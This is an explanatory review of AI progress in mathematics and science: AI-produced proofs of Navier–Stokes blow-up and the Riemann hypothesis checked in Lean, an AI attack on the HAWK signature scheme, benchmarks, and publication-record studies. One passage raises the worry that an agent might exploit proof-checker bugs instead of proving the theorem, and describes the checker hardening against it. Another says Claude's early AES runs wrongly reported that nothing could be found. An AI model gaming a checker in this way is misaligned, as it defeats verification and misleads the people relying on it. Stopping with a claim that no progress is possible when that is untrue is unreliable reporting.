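The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company took up the question on 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's Millennium Prize Problems. Its researchers used an unreleased model to work on all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, they told some groups of agents to prove flows stay smooth and others to prove they can break down.

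Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the answer 88 hours after the start. They found a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The fluid starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force, which the official problem allows.

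Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce and check a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs as code. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

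Lean checks only the formal proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds, but a mathematician who studies the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked it.

The dispute over credit concerns where the ideas came from. The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed a promising way to construct solutions to fluid equations that break down. Terence Tao (2026) describes the method as repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples that the slower motion amplifies. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic pursued this approach with help from Anthropic's language models. On 15 August they proved that solutions to the Euler equations with an outside force can break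 down, according to Scientific American.

Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI tackled Navier–Stokes after learning about this work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. The company acknowledges that the pair's result on the forced Euler problem came first, and points out that its own Euler result needs no force. It adds that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

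Outsiders cannot settle this without OpenAI's training records, but the answer might have come only a little later without OpenAI's 10,000 agents. In November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they generated the proof with heavy use of AI.

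### The Unique Games Conjecture

The computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying values for one variable and following the rules. But the conjecture states that, for any small ε and a large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold at once from puzzles where at most a share ε can. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems.

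Many results depend on this conjecture. One concerns splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October 2026, with a version in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, considers the construction in the proof completely new. If so, the AI supplied the central idea as well as the details.

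The proof was part of a much larger release. Torres cites a report that most of its 377 results each came from a single prompt. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) counts 372 results in 719 documents and criticises missing attribution and errors serious enough for a retraction. In November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean tests on many of these results. The size of the release is therefore a poor measure of progress, though each theorem that has passed those tests can count as one solved problem.

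### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s where that sum has no finite value. It equals zero at the negative even numbers, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly √x · log x.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in summer 2026, but raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The successful proof took months of work, with Alpöge repeatedly guiding Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of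 the problem, then moved to a setting where two ideas might be combined. Alpöge says Claude supplied a crucial idea towards the end.

On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. An attempt at a written version had passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge's description of it as an "unreadable travesty of slop". One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after four checks:

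- The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Code that quietly changed a definition could have proved something trivial.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in Lean itself.

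Bugs in proof checkers had become a realistic concern. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without instructions, but had just built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. NAS researchers had learned from weight sharing how badly a faulty evaluator can mislead a search, but the Lean community strengthened its evaluator before anything similar happened.

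AI also speeds up the checking of human work. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

### An attack on HAWK

A digital signature shows that a message came from its supposed sender. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist future quantum computers, and it was a candidate in a US government competition that began in 2022. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's researchers had Claude Mythos Preview attack HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The researcher was not an expert in lattices, the regular arrangements of points on which HAWK depends,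 and mostly gave the model advice on matters such as keeping track of ideas.

Earlier work had proved that a kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow a faster attack, but had not shown whether anyone could find one. Of the two Claude agents that investigated, one rejected the idea too early and the other found a way to exploit it. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, though their keys would have to be twice as long to give the security the designers intended. The research took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

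Anyone can check such an attack by choosing a key and seeing whether the program recovers it. According to SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES*, this takes about 3 hours 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores.

Claude's other result was much harder to check. It concerns a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, weakened to seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Claude made the best known attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack still requires about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can run it, and people had to verify the reasoning. Claude found the attack almost entirely on its own, but its early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher had to tell it to look for new ideas and not to switch to another target.

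| Result | Time to find it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 17 hours, including writing the Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Months, with an expert's guidance | About a day, once the Lean proof existed |
| HAWK | 60 hours, including checks | A few hours to recover a key |
| Seven-round AES | About a week | Nearly a month for two researchers |

Results in mathematics and cryptography are therefore easy to check only when they come as a formal proof or as a program that anyone can run.

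### What a solved problem is worth

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists objected in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) to how AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they consider solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then explained, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If companies produce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, solutions stop being a reliable sign of new ideas, and students lose problems that would have trained them.

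The Riemann proof fits this description closely. Mathematicians know the hypothesis is true, but few can yet explain why. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) also warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends the value of solutions in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, so a verified proof gives them another result to use, whether a person or an AI wrote it. He adds that learning which famous problems can be solved with enough computing is itself a discovery. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded researchers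 for the number of papers they publish. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well.

An answer can be useful before anyone has explained it. HAWK's designers needed to know about the weakness however Claude found it. A machine's answer can also prompt human work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant field, and people substantially improved the result within weeks.

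The number of these problems that AI has solved is unusually good evidence of what it can do. People chose the problems years or decades before the systems existed, many experts had failed to solve them, and a company's own judges don't decide whether the solutions are correct. But the medallists are right that the count does not measure how much mathematicians understand.

### How much carries over to the laboratory

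Several abilities behind these results are useful in any science. Claude began its work on HAWK with an extensive review of the literature, as Co-Scientist and Robin do in biomedicine. Long chains of reasoning can rule out weak hypotheses before anyone pays for an experiment, and thousands of agents can pursue different lines of inquiry at once.

A laboratory test cannot match the speed and certainty of a proof checker. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are correct. A proof checker passes exactly those 10. A laboratory test that detects 80% of correct proposals and wrongly passes 5% of the others passes 8 correct ones and about 500 wrong ones. Even if errors are independent between rounds, repeating the test on everything that passed leaves about 6 correct and 25 wrong, and a third round leaves about 5 correct and 1 wrong. Over the three rounds, the laboratory runs more than 10,500 tests and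 loses about half of the correct proposals.

The other limit is how long experiments take. If each one takes a day, the 88 hours that OpenAI's agents needed would allow only three complete rounds, however many agents were running. Zitnik and colleagues conclude that biomedical systems will have to plan over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes did not face these conditions.

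Solving a mathematical problem about a set of equations does not necessarily help the sciences that use them. Tao expected a theoretical answer on Navier–Stokes to change little in weather or climate modelling, because engineers and forecasters already know from experience where their simulations work and where they fail.

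## Controlled comparisons and benchmarks

Solving a famous conjecture shows what an AI system can do, but not how it compares with a scientist given the same task, time and budget. Controlled comparisons fix these conditions in advance. In some, people and models do the same task, and judges score the work without knowing who did it. In others, called benchmarks, models answer a standard set of questions so that researchers can compare them.

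### Research ideas before and after testing

The most careful comparison of AI and human ideas comes from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 paid researchers with ideas from an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher chose one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors or improving computer code, and wrote one idea for a new prompting method (a way of instructing a language model). The agent produced ideas on the same topics.

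The agent looked up relevant papers, wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote the human and AI ideas in a single style, so that the prose would not reveal the source. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the human ideas from the AI ones. 79 researchers then wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

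The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but these differences could easily be due to chance.

The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time on whether an idea was among the best or the worst, against 50% for guessing. The best language-model judge agreed with the reviewers only 53.3% of the time.

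A second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. It randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first study; 19 received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

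| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but that difference was not statistically significant with only 43 projects. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it does not show that the human ideas were better.

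One reason for the drop is that reviewers of a proposal tend to assume the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious. One excited its first reviewers partly because native speakers would rate a model's output. The researcher who carried it out used automatic ratings instead, and a later reviewer counted this as a weakness. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

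Some of the drop could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall when measured again. The 24 AI ideas had an average overall score of 5.38 before testing, while the 49 ideas that the agent ranked highest averaged 4.83. If luck explains that whole difference, it accounts for about 0.55 points of the 1.98-point drop. The remaining 1.43 points are more than twice the drop for human ideas.

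Both studies used a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods, so they are weak evidence about the ideas of current models in biology or chemistry. But the evaluation problem they found applies more widely. If experts' scores for untested ideas predict results so poorly, a system's ratings of its own ideas, such as Co-Scientist's, warrant even more caution.

### Picking the real result of a neuroscience study

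BrainBench tests whether a model can tell how an experiment turned out. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases", while keeping the text coherent. The test is to pick the original. A model is counted as choosing the version whose words it predicts better.

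The language models averaged 81.4% and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only answers from the people with the most expertise on each question raised the human score to 66.2%. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were also using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

A follow-up showed that the task requires little general ability. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design, only on 20 years of neuroscience papers. The largest had 774 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, yet it beat the experts, as did a version trained on the same texts spelled backwards. Success on BrainBench therefore seems to depend mostly on learning the patterns of a field's literature. Those patterns may include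 knowledge of how experiments usually turn out, but learning them is not the same as reasoning about a new experiment.

Picking between two abstracts is much easier than proposing a study, because somebody has already chosen the question and the method and reduced the possible results to two. In the terms used earlier for choosing experiments, picking one of two equally likely results takes one bit of information, while picking the best of 1,000 equally promising studies takes about ten. Researchers also write an abstract's background after they know the result, so it may contain hints that nobody would have before the experiment. A correct answer counts the same whether the study was important or trivial.

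A model that is good at BrainBench could still help choose experiments. If it gives one of two results a 95% probability, and its probabilities are well calibrated, running the experiment will resolve only 0.29 bits of uncertainty. A laboratory could spend its money on an experiment with a less predictable result instead. Luo and colleagues found that models were more often right when they were more confident, as this use requires.

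### Benchmarks of scientific work

LABBench2 covers the routine tasks of biological research. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, describe 1,912 tasks, written mostly by biologists or generated from their templates:

| Kind of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading papers, patents and trial records | 1,287 | Find the right paper and read a value from a figure |
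| Using databases | 86 | Retrieve a specific record from a biological database |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 125 | Find the error that explains a failed experiment |
| Working with DNA and protein sequences | 400 | Design the short strands of DNA needed to copy a gene |
| Planning a cloning experiment | 14 | Choose all the materials and steps for joining pieces of DNA into one molecule |

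Two-thirds of the tasks involve finding or reading documents, and fewer than 1% require a complete experimental plan. The reading tasks include 150 that go beyond simple look-up, in which the model has to work out why a panel of medical experts excluded a particular study from a review of the evidence.

Laurent and colleagues tested models from around the end of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on comparable tasks in LAB-Bench, the multiple-choice version from 2024. The models read figures well when given them as images, but did much worse when they first had to find the paper. Databases were difficult even for models that could search the web and run code.

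LABBench2 does not test physical laboratory work, tasks with unclear goals or projects that last for weeks. Laurent and colleagues report no scores for biologists on the new tasks, so a low score does not show that a person would do better. Several of the benchmark's developers work at Edison Scientific, the company that developed Kosmos, so they have a practical interest in such tests and experience of where the systems fail.

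*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's benchmark for physics, chemistry and biology. Its public version has 100 olympiad questions with short answers and 60 research questions, each of which should take a scientist at least three to five hours. One research question is how modifying certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule affects its electronic structure and reactivity. Scientists wrote a 10-point marking scheme for each research question, and a language model, GPT-5, marks the answers. An answer needs at least seven points to pass.

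GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions, up from 67.5% and 18% when it had less computing time to reason. The question writers discarded or changed many questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, so the scores probably understate those models' ability relative to other models. The test is entirely in text and has no human comparison. It also supplies the problems, so it barely tests the ability to propose new research directions.

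These scores are now about a year old. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of a much stronger model, don't include FrontierScience. They do include newer science benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |

Terminal-Bench Science has 70 tasks from real research work, such as analysing data and running simulations. Its top score nearly tripled from one model to the next, while scores on LifeSciBench hardly changed, so a single benchmark is a poor guide to progress in science as a whole. Scores also go out of date quickly. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top score on the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published results, was 21% in 2024. A model from late 2025 reached 78%,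 and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

The scoring rule can affect a benchmark result as much as the model does. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) reports that a team of agents passed 12.4% of tasks on its developers' test of research workflows, in which missing a single requirement means failing the task. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 90% of the time would pass about 12% of such tasks. It would do most of the work correctly, but a scientist would still have to check everything to find the errors.

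*FrontierPhysics* (November 2026) comes closer to a whole research project. 42 physicists based its 56 tasks on their own research, and agents must read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. People who examined the attempts found that the best agents' main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, which short questions about known science hardly test. These agents rarely failed because they lacked physics knowledge or could not carry out a step.

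### The case against autonomous AI scientists

Some researchers think that such weaknesses come from how developers build the systems. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that AI is useful as an assistant and that it can work autonomously in mathematics. They argue that present agents are unsuited to autonomous natural science, and that larger models and better tools alone will not change this. They give four grounds:

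- People still choose the problems, and AI draws them towards ones that are easy to measure. Bisht and colleagues call this the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions treat whatever they cannot measure as unimportant.
- Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge of laboratory work, so models cannot learn these from the literature.
- Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, which pulls the models' output towards the consensus.
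- Most benchmarks test single predictions, and agents rarely get feedback from physical experiments.

The running example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. Software can propose materials that conduct lithium well, but scientists must decide whether the main obstacle is conductivity, manufacturing cost or chemical stability. A model may also keep suggesting well-studied families of materials because its training data lacks the unpublished failures that led laboratories to give up on some of them.

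The first ground is consistent with the laboratory studies described earlier, in which people chose the targets. The second describes current training data well, but the barrier need not be permanent. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a model trained partly on unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at predicting how to make new compounds. A self-driving laboratory can record every failure, so developers could train later models on those records.

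The main evidence for the fourth ground is an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs by Ríos-García and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this paper. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. This is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to test hypotheses. But GPT-5 received measurements from Ginkgo's laboratory before designing each new batch of mixtures, and the 2026 yeast system based a successful hypothesis on its own earlier data. Bisht and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that current agents have no way to feed physical results back into the models behind their predictions.

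They respond to people who expect larger models to solve these problems by arguing that models cannot learn from more published successes what they would learn from failures. This is plausible for unpublished laboratory knowledge, but less so for reasoning, which has improved greatly with recent models. Their remedies include training on scientific simulations and giving agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly. Developers could make these changes, so the argument applies to the present design of AI scientists and does not imply that autonomous ones are impossible.

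### Do models converge on the same hypotheses?

Bisht and colleagues tested the third ground with 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI. They used 50 papers from a workshop on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model read a paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond the paper's findings. The model did this ten times per paper, without seeing its earlier answers.

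Software then turned each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. The similarity score is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Models from different companies, same paper | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Switching to another company's model therefore adds little variety. The researchers also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models counted as 3.6. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers counted as 6.5, so even clearly different ideas score well below ten.

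The experiment shows that the models converge, but not why. The instructions told them to base each hypothesis on a gap or open question that the paper identified. If a paper identifies only two or three, ten human scientists might converge as well, but the experiment included no scientists for comparison. The researchers also did not compare models before and after preference training, so they cannot show that this training causes the convergence, and they say only that the results are consistent with that explanation.

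No one rated the hypotheses either, so the models may have agreed on the best next step or merely on the most obvious one. A laboratory could check this simply by trying both common and rare hypotheses without knowing which were which. The common ones should succeed more often if agreement reflects good judgement, but no more often than the rare ones if it only reflects the consensus in the literature.

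The other comparisons provide some indirect evidence. Si and colleagues' agent wrote 4,000 ideas for each topic, and only about 200 were distinct, yet reviewers rated its best ideas as more novel than the human ones. A model can repeat itself and still produce ideas that seem original to experts. But this novelty advantage disappeared once researchers had carried out the ideas.

Luo and colleagues compared which BrainBench questions were difficult for each model and for the neuroscientists. The average correlation in difficulty was 0.75 between models but only 0.15 between models and people. When one model gets an answer wrong, others are therefore likely to make the same mistake, so agreement between models adds little independent support for an answer.

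How harmful convergence is depends on how good the shared ideas are. If each distinct hypothesis independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 65% with ten hypotheses and 27% with three. A single shared hypothesis with a 40% chance would be better than those three. The experiment is a good reason to include human ideas instead of only asking more models, but it does not show that the shared ideas are bad.

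### Machine-learning research by agents

Machine-learning research should suit AI agents better than laboratory science, because they can run the experiments themselves on computers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes earlier tests in which agents from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts at AI research tasks when time was short, but the experts did better with more time. The review found no later results for these tests, so it is unclear whether current agents still have this weakness.

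Newer agents can improve on human work when they can measure their progress with a score, as in architecture search. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) had agents try to improve published machine-learning methods on 20 scientific benchmarks. On average, every agent improved on the published methods. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was 6.8%, and GPT-5.4's was the smallest, at 4.4%.

Agents found it harder to explain a result in *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally. The agents had to find features in a language model, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. Several agents were good at finding a feature that was active when the concept appeared. The benchmark also tests whether strengthening the feature changes what the model writes, which is better evidence that the feature has a causal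 role. On this measure, the best agent scored 31.47 and features chosen by experts scored 57.75.

### The missing trial

None of these studies shows how much AI helps a working biologist, chemist or physicist. Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas, not access to AI, and their participants were computer scientists. Randomised trials of AI assistance for natural scientists are still rare. Benchmarks are a poor substitute for such trials, because a model that scores 25% alone might save an expert weeks of work, while one that scores 90% might waste time if its mistakes are hard to notice.

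In a useful trial, 60 laboratories might each register ten projects before starting them. A computer would randomly assign half of each laboratory's projects to use a new AI system, while the rest would keep the laboratory's usual tools, which may already include some AI. The difference in results between the two groups would be the new system's counterfactual contribution, meaning what it adds to what would have happened anyway. A third group could receive the same money for a research assistant or more experiments, to show whether AI is the best use of the budget.

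The organisers would have to define success in advance, for example as a new finding within two years that an independent laboratory can reproduce. Judges would assess the results without knowing which projects had used the system. The trial would also record working hours, costs and failed projects.

Such a trial would be expensive. If 20% of projects succeed without the system and 30% succeed with it, the trial needs about 290 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Si and colleagues needed more than 4,400 hours of work to complete 43 short projects. A trial that measured how quickly scientists finish a data analysis could be much smaller, but it would reveal less about discovery.

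Scientists would also know which projects had AI help, and might apply what they learned from the AI to the other projects. Assigning whole laboratories to one group or the other would reduce this problem, but would require more laboratories. The AI system would probably be out of date before a two-year trial ended. The organisers could let laboratories upgrade to newer models as they appeared. The trial would then measure the value of continuing access to AI instead of that of one model.

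## What publication records show

Without large randomised trials, researchers have looked for the effects of AI in the publication record, which covers millions of papers across almost every field. The main weakness of this evidence is that scientists choose whether to use AI. Those who do may already have been publishing more or working in faster-growing fields, so a difference between users and non-users may not be caused by AI.

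### Scientists who use AI publish more

The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers wanted to study scientists who use AI methods, so they left out computer science and mathematics, which produce most of the papers that develop those methods.

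A language model called BERT classified each paper as using AI or not, based on its title and abstract. Its positive training examples were papers from AI journals and conferences, and its negative examples were a random sample of other papers in the six fields. BERT flagged 310,957 papers as using AI, or 0.75% of the total. Most of the record predates ChatGPT, so "AI" here mainly means older machine learning, such as networks that classify medical images.

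Experts then labelled 220 papers from each field without seeing BERT's answers. Measured against their labels, BERT had an F1 score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that BERT found. Because AI papers are so rare, even a low error rate matters. If BERT wrongly flagged 0.1% of the papers that didn't use AI, that would add about 41,000 false cases, or 13% of everything it flagged.

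Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. (Hao and colleagues write "3.02 times more papers", which could mean four times as many. But the University of Chicago, a co-author's institution, gives the figure as "3.02 times as many" in *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*.) Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

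### How a threefold gap can arise without any effect

Part of the gap could come from how the study identifies AI users. A scientist counts as a user after publishing AI papers, so scientists who publish more have more chances to qualify. Suppose AI has no effect on output and each paper has a 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with 10 papers then has a 7% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers has a 20% chance. If half of all scientists write 10 papers and half write 30, the users will have written 28% more papers on average than the non-users.

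The gap grows as output becomes more unequal. If AI papers are rare and scattered at random, users publish roughly 1 + (s/m)² times as much as non-users, where m is the average number of papers per scientist and s is the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1.4 times the average would produce a threefold gap by itself. AI papers are not scattered at random, so this calculation does not estimate the study's bias, but it shows that the bias could be large.

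Other differences between scientists could also contribute to the pattern. A well-funded laboratory can afford both more staff and more computing, and a scientist in a fast-growing field will get more citations with or without AI. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern in all six fields, among scientists who had published continuously for several years, and among those with similar early careers. These checks make it less likely that selection explains the whole pattern. But two scientists with similar early careers can still differ later in funding, ambition or choice of topic, and a field as broad as biology contains both growing and shrinking specialities.

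Detection errors may have the opposite effect, because BERT misses AI use that the title and abstract don't mention. This puts some AI users in the comparison group and could hide part of a real difference. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "helps" scientists publish 3.02 times more papers, but they also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish whether AI caused the gap, and the evidence supports only this more cautious statement.

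### Does AI narrow the range of topics?

The same study reports that AI reduces the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. To measure range, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, as Bisht and colleagues did with hypotheses, and treated the list as the coordinates of a point. In each field, they drew 1,000 AI papers at random, measured the distance from the batch's centre to its farthest paper, and repeated this 1,000 times. They did the same for other papers. The median distance was shorter for AI papers in all six fields, and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

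The measurement compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers make up less than 1% of the record, so they can cover a narrower range of topics without narrowing science as a whole. Science would narrow only if AI drew scientists away from other topics, which the measurement cannot detect. The software may also rate AI papers as similar because their abstracts share terms such as "neural network", even when their subjects differ.

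Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as researchers crowding around popular problems, with little exchange between the groups working on them. However, the papers that build on a given AI paper cover a slightly wider range of topics than those that build on a non-AI paper.

Their explanation for the narrowing is that AI use is concentrated where data are plentiful. AI use was almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. The explanation is plausible because machine-learning models need examples to learn from. If it is right, a tool that works well with little data might have a different effect.

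### Language models and the number of manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied a narrower use of AI, help with writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the words in human-written abstracts from before 2023 with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of the same abstracts, then flagged later abstracts whose vocabulary resembled the rewrites. They treated an author's first flagged paper as the point of adoption.

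Their comparison follows the same authors over time, so authors who were always prolific don't distort the result as they could in a simple comparison of users and non-users. Suppose an author goes from 2.0 papers a year to 3.0 after adopting a language model, while similar authors who have not adopted one go from 2.0 to 2.2. The adopter's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.1, so the increase associated with adoption is 1.5/1.1 − 1, or about 36%. The researchers also excluded the core AI specialities, where the number of papers was growing rapidly anyway.

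| Archive | Fields | Preprints | Increase, all adopters | Increase, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mostly mathematics, physics and computer science | 1.2 million | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 221,000 | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law and humanities | 676,000 | 59.8% | 88.9% |

Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries had smaller increases, ranging from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. This is to be expected if language models mainly save time for people who write English as a second language, though names are a crude guide to first language.

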